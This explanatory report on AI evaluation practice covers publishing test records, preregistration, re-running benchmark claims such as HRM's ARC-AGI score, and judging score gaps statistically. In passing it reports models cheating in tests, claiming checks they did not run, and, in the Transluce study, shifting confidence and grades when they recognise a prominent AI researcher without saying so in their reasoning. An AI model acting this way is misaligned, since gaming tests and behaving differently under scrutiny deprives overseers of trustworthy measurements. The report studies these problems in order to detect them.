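Surveys avoid this problem but again rely on people's own estimates, which can be exaggerated. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of three times. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. The survey and the follow-up trial covered different people, tools and tasks, so exaggeration may not explain the whole difference between their results.

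Newer studies are designed to measure the effect without asking anyone to give up AI. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared the two models only with each other, so it did not measure how much either helps compared with working without AI.

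METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew partly on staff surveys. Its other sources were interviews, staffing data, computing power and internal test results, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The size of the effect therefore remained uncertain, even with far better data than a survey provides.

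None of these studies tested how well people judge whether a model's answers are correct, but they show that confidence and daily experience are poor substitutes for a recorded comparison.

### A rule for using self-reports

A model's account of itself can help a tester decide what to test, but the published claim should be based on a result that doesn't depend on that account or on the tester's memory.

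| Statement | What it can suggest | What must accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| Model: "I can do this" or "I can't" | A task worth testing | Scores on a set of such tasks, with more than one prompt and a larger budget before reporting a failure |
| Model: "I would never do that" | Very little about this model | Its measured behaviour in those situations |
| Model: "I know the answer" | Which answers to check first | Its hit rate and false-alarm rate on questions with known answers |
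| Model: "I checked it" | Where to look in the log | The logged check and its result, or a check by the tester |
| Tester: "It halves my working time" | A trial worth running | Recorded times for tasks assigned at random to work with or without AI |

Self-reports are the right data when the claim is about what a model tells people. A tester who asks M 100 times, in several wordings, whether it can open web links can report that it usually tells users it cannot. To report that M actually lacks this ability, the tester has to give it links to open.

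## What must a tester publish so that others can check the result?

The MIT students could work quickly because the team had released its data and code. Official advice broadly agrees on what a tester should publish. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from the Canadian AI safety institute, lists what evaluators should at least state: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. A checker needs more detail, and the record below is a reasonable minimum for somebody testing a model from outside.

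| What to publish | Error it lets a reader catch |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider and dates of the run | The tester and the checker used different systems under the same name |
| Full prompts, including standing instructions | The prompt contained the answer, or its wording suited only one model |
| Settings, such as output limit, number of tries and temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words) | The limit cut answers short, or several tries passed for one |
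| Harness code | A bug raised or lowered the score |
| The tasks, or a description of the sample and how the tester chose it | Some questions had no answer, or the tester picked easy or hard ones |
| Every attempt, including failures and abandoned runs | The published score is the best of many |
| Grading rules, and how well the grader agrees with people | A script rejected correct answers, or an AI grader accepted wrong ones |
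| Raw outputs and logs | The model looked up the answer or skipped a check |
| Cost in tokens, time and money | The model failed because its budget was small, or a rival had a bigger one |
| Funding and ties to AI companies | An interest in the result that gives readers reason to look harder |
| Choices made after seeing results | The tester fitted the rules to the score |

Testers sometimes change a benchmark but keep its name. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used ProtocolQA, a published test about laboratory procedures, but replaced the multiple-choice format with open questions to make the test harder and more realistic. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of a change that can improve a test but must be well documented for readers to follow it. Otherwise, readers might compare the new score with scores on the easier original.

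An average score can also hide whether a model fails the same tasks each time. Suppose two models each pass 70 of 100 tasks on every run. One always fails the same 30, while the other fails a different 30 each time. A user can avoid giving the first model the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses this distinction to argue for publishing how much the result on each task varies between runs.

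Transcripts, the full logs of what a model wrote and did, reveal still more. The Princeton researchers had an AI model read transcripts from a customer-service test and found that the most common rule violations were incorrect charges and refunds. The final scores did not show this. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has used similar tools to find models cheating in its own tests, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Testers have to remove personal data before publishing transcripts.

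One person can keep a record like this. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a single-author audit of how AI agents answer questions, comes with a spreadsheet that links every number in the paper to a specific place in a file, so a reader who doubts a figure can look up its source. The paper also discloses that AI assistants helped with the software, analysis and writing, and that independent human checking of its statements was only partial.

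### Writing the plan down first

Even a full record may not show whether the tester chose the rules before or after seeing the score. In preregistration, the tester writes a plan before the main run and files it with a public registry that dates it. The plan gives the model, tasks, prompt, number of runs and grading rule, along with the results that would count for or against the claim. In the final report, the tester compares what happened with the plan and explains every departure from it.

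Selective reporting can mislead even if every published number is accurate. Suppose a tester compares two equally good models on 20 independent benchmarks, using a statistical test that wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the tester publishes only one benchmark with a false difference, readers will see what looks like solid evidence that one model is better. If the tester also published a plan listing all 20 benchmarks, readers could see that 19 results are missing.

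Most countries now require drug researchers to register the methods and analysis of clinical trials in advance, because companies had often hidden evidence that a drug did not work or had side effects. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) propose a similar procedure for AI evaluations. Evaluators set goals, design the test and plan the work, then register the plan before carrying it out. They may change the plan later if they document and justify the change. The paper cites evidence from other sciences that registration tends to reduce false positives, but how much it would improve AI testing is still unknown.

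The tester should state in the plan how they will interpret the score. McCaslin and colleagues give an example for a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60%, the level of human novices, would be strong evidence that the model lacked expert ability. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it had this ability, so further testing would be needed. A tester who sets the threshold after seeing the score can choose one that supports the conclusion they want.

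Prompts are harder to settle in advance because finding a good one takes trial and error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore asks evaluators to log what they changed in each revision, why, and how it affected the results. The tester can then register the final prompt before the main run.

Preregistration doesn't guarantee that a test is honest or well designed. A dishonest tester can run the test in private and register the plan only after seeing a result they like. A careful plan can also miss a flaw in the test. For example, the Apple team could have preregistered its unsolvable River Crossing puzzles without noticing the problem. Exploratory testing doesn't need a plan, as long as the tester labels it as exploratory.

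### How much do published claims disclose?

Most of the evidence concerns documents from AI developers. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury (2026) used a six-field reproducibility rubric to assess whether a reader could verify 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with each claim. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because of ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the material needed to understand the evaluation.

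The other 79% may still be true, but readers have to take them on trust. The study is a small proof of concept, so the exact percentage matters less than the causes. A tester can fix two of these without running anything again, by defining "solves" and publishing the prompt.

A second study, *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026), examined what developers say is new about their models in a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Twenty-eight of the reports made a total of 73 claims about a new design or training method. To test such a claim, a developer has to train the model with and without the new design or method while keeping its size, data and amount of training the same. The reports gave such a comparison for 19 claims (26%). For another 20, they gave a comparison that also changed other things, and for the remaining 34 they gave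 none.

The reports often left out other basic information too:

| What the report disclosed | Reports, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| More than one training run, or the spread between runs | 4 |
| Re-tests of all the rival models under one set-up | 8 |
| An evaluation by a third party | 8 |
| The amount of training data, in tokens | 29 |
| The computing power used | 12 |
| The data mixture, number of tokens and computing power together | 1 |

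In 22 reports, some or all of the scores for rival models came from other reports, where the test conditions may have been different.

Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, classified the reports behind these counts, and a third, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that every quotation they relied on was in the report, but no human has checked whether the models understood the quotations correctly. The first two models agreed fairly well on how developers had tested their claims, but poorly on whether a report fully described its data mixture. The sample also left out open-weight models whose documentation links to no paper, so disclosure across all open-weight models may well be worse than in the sample.

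Türkoğlu proposes seven rules for such reports. Two apply to outside testers, who should report more than one run or say that there was only one, and should re-test the rival models or say which scores are copied. The rules about training data and computing power don't apply, because outside testers did not train the model. Disclosing a single run or copied scores takes no computing power, though Türkoğlu concedes that it makes a claim look weaker.

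The closest evidence on outside testers comes from *Evaluation Cards*, in which Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked these results for a few settings needed to re-run a test, chiefly the temperature and the output limit. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. In 180 cases, both a developer and an outside party had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. In those cases, the outside parties reported 16.6% of the settings on average, and the developers reported none.

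Outsiders therefore did better than developers, but still left out most of what a checker would need. The comparison is imperfect because much of the collection comes from leaderboards and automatic conversion of existing records, so a blank may mean that the tester published a setting elsewhere but it was never entered in the database. The database's preregistration field is empty for every benchmark, possibly for the same reason.

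The missing settings matter because people can't explain why scores disagree without them. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which different organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second score to compare.

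The outside parties in the collection are mostly organisations that publish results in bulk. There appears to be no comparable count for individuals who post a score or a screenshot on social media. Their posts probably contain no more detail than a leaderboard does, but this is a guess.

### Two reporting standards compared

A tester who wants a checklist can choose between a general one, NIST AI 800-2, and a demanding one, STREAM. NIST AI 800-2, a US draft from January 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of any kind. It is voluntary, and its intended readers include outside evaluators. STREAM covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for the reports that AI companies publish with new models, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and other organisations.

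Three of the nine practices in the NIST draft concern analysis and reporting. The first is to analyse results statistically and state the uncertainty. The second is to share details and data. The draft suggests publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, and describes the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The third is to make claims that go no further than the evidence. For agents, the draft also treats limits on tokens, time and cost as part of the test procedure, as The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes with approval.

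STREAM has 28 criteria, which readers can use to grade a report, giving one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. It is much more specific than the NIST draft, which asks for details of the evaluation. STREAM asks how many items the test had, how the evaluator chose them if they were part of a longer test, who wrote the grading criteria, and whether anyone compared an automatic grader with human graders. It also requires at least one sample question with an answer, and a statement of whether that question is typical. All of this must be in a single document, so that readers don't have to piece it together.

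For an individual tester, STREAM's questions are the better starting point because they are harder to answer vaguely. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of them could be answered in a few sentences. Some apply only to companies, such as how long staff had to interpret the results before the model's release. One sample answer can satisfy STREAM's request for raw material, while the NIST draft encourages evaluators to share item-level results and transcripts. A tester would do well to answer the relevant STREAM questions and publish the item-level results and transcripts too.

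STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it well enough for readers to see the flaws. That is sensible for a reporting standard, but a high grade is not evidence that the claim is true.

In the Canadian paper's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If a second model gets 87, readers have little reason to think it is better. The interval describes how the model would do on other questions of the same kind, which is different from its score on these 100 questions. NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may confuse different notions of performance, so a tester should say which kind of performance the interval describes.

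### What to hold back

The argument for publishing everything is that readers then don't have to trust the tester. The MIT students found unanswerable questions by reading the test, and a summary by the team probably wouldn't have mentioned them. A tester who is allowed to withhold material can also withhold mistakes, on purpose or not.

ISED accepts that openness should be the default but makes three exceptions. The first is hazardous data, because a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain correct instructions for building one. The second is methods for getting past a model's safeguards, because a full description of a successful attack would let anyone repeat it. The third is test questions that the tester wants to reuse, because publishing them risks contamination.

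When data is hazardous, ISED recommends publishing how the evaluators made and validated the dataset instead of the data itself, with invented examples if necessary. It also distinguishes three audiences: the public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need the full details to fix a weakness. STREAM recommends that a company leaving out a sensitive detail give it to an independent party, whose statement about it then appears in the report.

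Keeping test questions secret protects the test from contamination but also makes its errors harder for others to find. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) suggests that transparency should apply mainly to procedures, evaluators' credentials and evidence that the test is valid, and not necessarily to questions still in use. Publishing this information helps, but somebody other than the tester still needs to read the questions, because even a good procedure can produce one with a missing diagram.

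Testers often compromise by publishing part of the test and keeping the rest secret. If a later model does much better on the published part than on the secret part, contamination is a likely reason. ISED warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators have to withhold a large share to reduce the risk substantially, though how large is still debated.

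A tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret file, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. A checker who later sees the file can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the questions or the answer key, but can't use it to judge whether the questions were any good.

Most individual testers have little reason to use these exceptions. Fifty homemade logic puzzles, for example, are not hazardous, and a tester who does not plan to reuse them loses little by publishing them all. ISED also says that expectations should be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk, so a hobbyist's puzzle result does not need the same paperwork as a weapons test.

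### A vague claim, rewritten

Take an invented social media post: "Spent all week testing M on contracts. Hopeless. It gets the dates wrong half the time." A reader cannot tell which version of M the author used, what kind of contracts or dates were involved, or how many there were. Suppose the author then ran a proper test. The statement might read:

> **M-2 gave the correct last date for cancelling in 54 of 100 office leases (95% confidence interval for similar leases: 44% to 63%).** *Model.* The tester ran version m-2-1014 through provider P's programming interface on 9–11 November 2026, with high reasoning effort, default temperature and no tools. No answer reached the output limit of 8,000 tokens. *Tasks.* A script drew 100 leases at random from 640 in a public database of company filings. Two property lawyers worked out each date separately, disagreed on six, and settled those before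 the run. Each prompt included the full lease. *Attempts.* M-2 answered once per lease in each run. The first run was the planned result, and two repeats scored 51 and 57. The tester made no other runs on these leases. Beforehand, she tried five prompts on 20 other leases and kept the best, which scored 12. *Grading.* A script compared the dates and counted a missing date as wrong. Under the plan, registered on 7 November, only one date format was accepted, which gave a score of 47. After reading the answers, the tester decided to accept other formats, which added seven. *Interpretation.* Under the plan, a score below 70% would mean "not dependable for this task". The test did not cover other contracts, other questions or higher reasoning settings. *Files.* The plan, prompts and code are public, as are 20 of the leases with their correct dates and all of M-2's answers. For the other 80, only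 pass or fail in each run is public, because the tester will use them again. A hash of the full file is public, and checkers can ask to see the file. *Cost and interests.* The tester made 400 calls to the model and paid the $38 cost herself. She works for a firm that reviews leases by hand.

The post's "half the time" is about right for these leases, but the test doesn't support the claim of "hopeless" at contracts in general. Readers who distrust the late change to the grading rule can use the score of 47 instead. The verdict stays the same because both scores are below 70%.

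A lawyer could check M-2's answers against the 20 published leases without running a model, and a programmer could re-run those 20 for about $2. Checking the other 80 would still require the tester's cooperation. The social media post could say only "M-2 found the right cancellation date in 54 of 100 office leases" and link to the full statement.

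## How is a result re-run, and what difference counts as a failure?

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI company in Singapore, published a paper on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small puzzle-solving system. They reported that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Posts about the paper drew more than four million views on X, so ARC Prize, the non-profit that maintains the puzzles, decided to check the claim. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes a check that was much more thorough than most.

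The steps below are ordered roughly from cheap to expensive. Each changes as little as possible so that the checker can trace a drop in the score to its cause.

### Fix the claim

HRM's headline claim was that a brain-inspired design had scored 41% after training on only about 1,000 tasks. That combines three claims. The first is that the system got this score on 400 public tasks, which a checker can test by repeating the run. The second, which readers will assume, is that the system would do about as well on other puzzles of the same kind, and testing that takes new puzzles. The third is that the design produced the score, and to test that the checker has to run a version without the design. A checker should write down beforehand what result would count against each claim, for the same reason that a tester registers a plan.

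The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science begins with a written purpose and a precise definition of the ability the test should measure. It covers how to run a test in detail but not how to interpret the results, so it doesn't define how large a difference counts as a failure.

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited his own work and found that some parts of a study can hold up much better than others. He had asked eight open models to pick out the rules and conditions in written prompts, several times each, and ranked the models by how consistently they answered. Of the seven claims and assumptions he examined, only the claim that gpt-oss:120b was the least consistent model remained strongly supported. He found nearly all the problems by reanalysing data he already had.

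### Confirm which model is answering

A provider may compress a model, change its configuration or run it on buggy software, and an average score may not reveal any of this. The International Network recommends a small trial run to check whether the results roughly match the developer's scores or other published ones. This works less well when the developer's score is the claim being tested. A checker can then use a different benchmark on which several independent parties have already reported results.

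Sometimes a result can't be re-run because the provider has withdrawn the model. Sarkar took his main measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models in his ranking and ten of the fifteen he named anywhere in the study. Nobody can repeat that study as he ran it. He saved 293 raw outputs, so others can redo the analysis, but he can't prove which models produced those outputs because, like any customer, he requested the models by name. In such a case, the checker should report that the result can no longer be re-run and should not count that for or against the result.

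HRM was easier to check because ARC Prize could run its public code. But HRM trains on the puzzles and answers them in a single run, so each re-run trains a new copy of the model, which may differ slightly from the one in the paper.

### Re-grade the original outputs

If the tester saved the model's answers, a checker can mark them again without paying for new model calls. This often reveals errors in the answer key.

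*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark of 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. The team at first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems that it had solved. The specialists rechecked those problems and found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. After the final runs, the team also found that two questions had not fully specified which conventions to use, and its marking allows for the choices the models made.

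Automatic graders make mistakes too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a Yale-led team (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had physicists trace the causes of 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. They blamed a flawed question or answer key for 194, the grader for 95 and the model for only 19. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equal value (√6/18)P.

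A corrected score can rise just because questions the model got wrong were removed, though. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written problems, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists removed 86 flawed questions from the original 202, leaving 116. They had looked for flaws only among questions that the model got wrong on every attempt in a separate run, so any flawed questions it got right stayed in. The original score of 47.3% is about 96 correct answers, which would be 83% of 116, so removing those questions could by itself account for the whole rise.

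Ansari and colleagues respond that the model had often solved the removed questions correctly, regardless of the answer key. Their result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, is clearer. They reviewed every question, fixed 29 and dropped one, and the same model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Programming benchmarks grade solutions with software tests instead of an answer key, and these tests can reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not reliably solved. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the tasks. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed.

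OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. It then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Some tests were too lax and passed incomplete work. This was the fault human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks. A checker therefore also has to regrade a sample of the passes, because regrading only the failures cannot lower a score.

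The arithmetic also needs redoing from the raw results. Sarkar had measured some prompts more than once and needed a rule for which measurements to keep. Under one sensible rule, 27.6% of his results were perfectly consistent, compared with 20.5% under another. He first calculated a difference of only about four points, because he had changed the figures for one model instead of applying the second rule to all the models.

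### Repeat the original run

The checker next gives the model the same tasks with the same prompts, harness and settings. The International Network advises starting with a small subset to catch bugs before paying for the full run, and labelling every log so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for the real one. It also warns that outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how the provider batches requests, so a single repeat is weak evidence about a small difference. Even so, cost often limits testers to a single run. Chandra and colleagues ran their full set of problems once per model and set-up, and ARC Prize also relies on single runs.

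When a re-run fails completely, the checker's own software may be at fault. Sarkar originally reported that DeepSeek and Zhipu models were inaccessible. He later noticed that his program stopped waiting for a response after 60 seconds, which reasoning models can easily exceed, and recorded the result as a connection failure. In a later trial of 11 models, eight failed when he capped their output at 1,500 tokens but gave valid answers with 8,000. By then the provider had retired the original models, so he could not establish what had gone wrong, and he withdrew the claim.

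A re-run can also score lower than the original because the checker's elicitation was weaker. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark from ARC Prize, consists of small games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored at most 62.7% on the hidden games with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, while the other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

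A checker who tried to repeat the 99.9% in the standard harness would have got a score at least 37 points lower, although nothing was wrong with the original score. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the other measures how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. ARC Prize now reports results from both.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although only the 7.8% came from the standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

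### Vary the prompt, the grader and the user

A score that stays the same in an exact repeat may still depend on details that the claim leaves out. If M solves 70% of tasks with the tester's prompt and 50% with four paraphrases of it, the claim holds only for the tester's wording. The International Network says evaluators may adapt the prompt to each model if they want its best performance, but should always judge the outputs by the same criteria. Where an AI model does the grading, evaluators can add a second grader and measure how often the two agree.

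The user's identity can also affect a result. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, published *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, who gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities. These came in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. With the well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.5 percentage points less confident that it could solve hard problems than with the ordinary Americans. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale.

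The difference was larger for some individuals. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence that it would do what it had just said fell by 5.0 points. The researchers then compared her with ordinary users on 24 models from several developers. Reported confidence was lower with her for 22 models, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of those.

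Reading the logs would rarely reveal this. In the main experiment, the models' reasoning mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of trials. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that some older models had revealed it in their reasoning but newer ones no longer did.

The study measured how confident models were about hard problems, not how many they solved, so it isn't evidence that ordinary capability scores depend on who runs the test. The effect could matter more for claims about how willing a model is to help, or for tests graded by an AI model. The version of Claude Code that Zhong and colleagues tested put the user's e-mail address into the model's context when the user had logged in with an Anthropic account, but not when they paid through the programming interface. An easy partial precaution is for both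 the tester and the checker to use the programming interface and keep their names out of folders and settings files that the model can read.

### Test on tasks the model has not seen

Repeating a run on public tasks can't show whether the model already knew the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of a published fix from SWE-bench Verified. To reduce this risk, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives top scores only for hidden tasks.

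ARC Prize ran HRM on 100 hidden puzzles, which took just over nine hours and cost $148.50. HRM can answer only puzzles included in its training, so it was trained on the hidden puzzles' worked examples, but not on the test answers. Sapient had done the same with the public puzzles, and ARC Prize did not count this as a leak. HRM solved 32% of the hidden puzzles, 9 percentage points below the published score.

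Whether 9 points is a lot depends on the number of tasks. The standard error of a proportion estimates how much a score would typically vary if the tester drew a different random set of equally hard tasks:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the proportion solved and n is the number of tasks.

- For the public tasks, √(0.41 × 0.59 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 points.
- For the hidden tasks, √(0.32 × 0.68 / 100) = 0.047, or 4.7 points.
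- For the gap between two separate sets, the squares add up: √(2.5² + 4.7²) = 5.3 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. That gives 9 ± 10.3, or about −1 to 19 points.

The interval includes zero, so HRM could be equally good at both kinds of task and have scored lower on the hidden ones by chance. It also includes 19, which would mean that the true rate on hidden tasks was barely half of what Sapient reported. A hundred tasks are too few to decide between these possibilities. If ARC Prize had found the same 32% on 400 hidden tasks, the interval would have been about 2 to 16, and chance would no longer be a good explanation.

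Even then, the gap would not have proved that HRM was overfitted, meaning too closely adapted to the public tasks. The calculation assumes that both sets are equally hard, but ARC Prize had never matched them for difficulty. It now describes the public tasks as easier, so even a system that isn't overfitted should lose some points on the hidden set. Judging from experience with the benchmark rather than from the formula, ARC Prize called the 9-point drop "on the high side of normal variation". It reasoned that if HRM had been overfitted, the hidden score could have fallen to 10% or less.

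The formula also assumes that one task's result does not affect another's. Chandra and colleagues included a group of linked problems, on which an early sign error by the open-weight model GLM 5.3 spread from one problem to the next. This error largely explains why GLM solved 21 of the 50 problems with web search but 26 without it. Similarly, an unlucky training run could lower HRM's score on many puzzles at once. Where wording and graders also vary, the simple formula can greatly understate the uncertainty. Sarkar cites research that found such standard errors to be 40% to 60% too small.

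### Compare the same tasks one by one

When the repeat uses the same tasks, the calculation above usually gives too wide an interval, because task difficulty doesn't vary between the runs. The checker can instead count the tasks whose result changed. Suppose M passes 140 of 200 tasks in the original run and 132 in the repeat, a drop of 4 points. If M failed 14 tasks it had passed before and passed 6 it had failed, the standard error of the drop is roughly √(14 + 6)/200, or 2.2 points. The interval runs from about −0.4 to 8.4, so chance could explain the drop. If M failed 8 tasks it had passed before and passed no new ones, the drop is still 4 points, but the standard error is only 1.4 and the interval runs from about 1 to 7. That suggests something changed, such as the model version. The checker can tell these cases apart only if the tester published a result for each task.

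A claim that one model beats another needs more evidence than their order in a table. Sarkar tested his ranking by bootstrapping, which means he drew prompts at random from his own set, with repeats allowed, recalculated the ranking, and repeated this thousands of times. The model in last place stayed there in 99% of the draws. The top two kept their places in only 68%, and the four in the middle in 27% to 48%. He could identify the least consistent model but not the most consistent, partly because the first-place model had completed only three prompts.

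### Set a tolerance

Some organisations fix an acceptable gap in advance. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* accepts a new score if the results on public and hidden tasks are close enough, and defines "close enough" separately for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Largest accepted gap | How the task sets compare |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 points | Public tasks are easier, so the public score should be higher |
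| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 points | The two sets are closely matched |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 points | Public games are harder, so the hidden score should be higher |

The differences make sense, since a gap of 9 points is unremarkable on ARC-AGI-1 but would be suspicious on ARC-AGI-2. HRM would pass the current rule for ARC-AGI-1 by one point. But the rule depends only on the size of the gap, not its direction. On ARC-AGI-3, a system that did 12 points better on the public games would also pass, although ARC Prize expects the opposite, and a checker should want to know why the system did better on those games.

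A narrow tolerance can also reject honestly reported results. If a system can solve half of all ARC-AGI-2 tasks and is tested on two random sets of 120, the standard error of the gap between its scores is √(2 × 0.25/120), or 6.5 points, so the scores would differ by more than 3 points nearly two times in three. Matching the sets for difficulty reduces these chance gaps, but probably not enough to make 3 points a safe limit for a mid-range score. The gaps are much smaller at very low scores, such as HRM's 2% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

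A small gap between public and hidden scores also doesn't prove that the scores are reliable. ARC Prize sends its hidden tasks to outside companies whenever it tests their models, and the companies agree not to keep the data. If the gap shrinks over the years, the hidden tasks may have leaked.

A checker can judge a single claim by comparing the interval for the difference between the two scores with a tolerance. The claimed score passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies beyond it. If the interval crosses the limit, the test was too small to tell. HRM's hidden score is undecided by this standard, because the interval of −1 to 19 points crosses the 10-point limit. The standard is stricter than ARC Prize's rule, and few re-runs on 100 tasks would give a clear answer.

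### Remove parts of the method

A re-run that matches perfectly still leaves open why the system scored as it did. HRM's inventors credited its design, in which a slow planning module and a fast working module take turns. To test this, ARC Prize carried out ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system and keep the rest:

| Change | Effect on the public tasks |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Score within about 5 points of HRM's |
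| Let the system revise its answer once instead of never | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight rounds of revision instead of one | Score about doubles |
| Train only on the 400 test puzzles' examples and leave out 560 other puzzles | 31% instead of 41% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

A transformer is the standard design behind today's language models. ARC Prize had not tuned its transformer for the task, and HRM used more computing power, so HRM's design may account for less than the full 5-point gap. By the formula above, a 5-point gap between two scores on 400 tasks has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gap could also be due to chance.

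HRM's published score was roughly right, but the paper's explanation for it was mostly wrong. Letting the system revise its own answers, which the paper had said little about, raised the score substantially, especially when HRM did this during training. Most of the performance, however, came from training on the examples in the test puzzles themselves. When trained without the 560 other puzzles, HRM kept about three-quarters of its score. ARC Prize still considered 32% impressive for such a small model.

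Individual testers can't retrain a commercial model, but they can take away web search, worked examples or extra attempts to see how the score changes. Chandra and colleagues ran their physics problems with and without web search. Astra's score fell from 49 to 46 out of 50. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times, but it solved two problems only without web search and others only with it. With one run of each kind, nobody can tell whether web search or chance caused these differences.

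## Who should do the checking, and who should pay?

ARC Prize was well placed to check HRM. It had hidden puzzles, staff who knew the benchmark, and access to Sapient's public code. The run was also cheap. Few claims have such an obvious checker. Several other parties could do the work, but each falls short in skill, independence, access, speed or cost.

| Checker | Skill | Independence | Access | Speed and cost |
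|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original tester | Knows the test better than anyone | None | All of the tester's own records | Hours; almost free |
| Volunteers and peers | Varies from beginner to expert | Usually good, but rarely declared | Whatever the tester published | Hours to never; unpaid |
| Journals and conferences | Specialist reviewers | Usually good | The paper and any shared files | Months; mostly unpaid |
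| Benchmark owners | Expert in one test | Depends on their donors and customers | Hidden tasks | Days to weeks; a run can cost thousands of dollars |
| Specialist evaluators | High | Disputed | Sometimes unreleased models and company staff | Weeks to months; expensive |
| The model's developer | High | None | Logs, training data and exact model version | Fast; cheap for the developer |
| Government institutes | High in a few fields | Free of company money, exposed to politics | Sometimes unreleased models | Weeks to months; taxpayers pay |
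| Accredited audit firms | Strong on records, less proven on models | Formal rules, but the client usually pays | Whatever the contract allows | Weeks to months; expensive |

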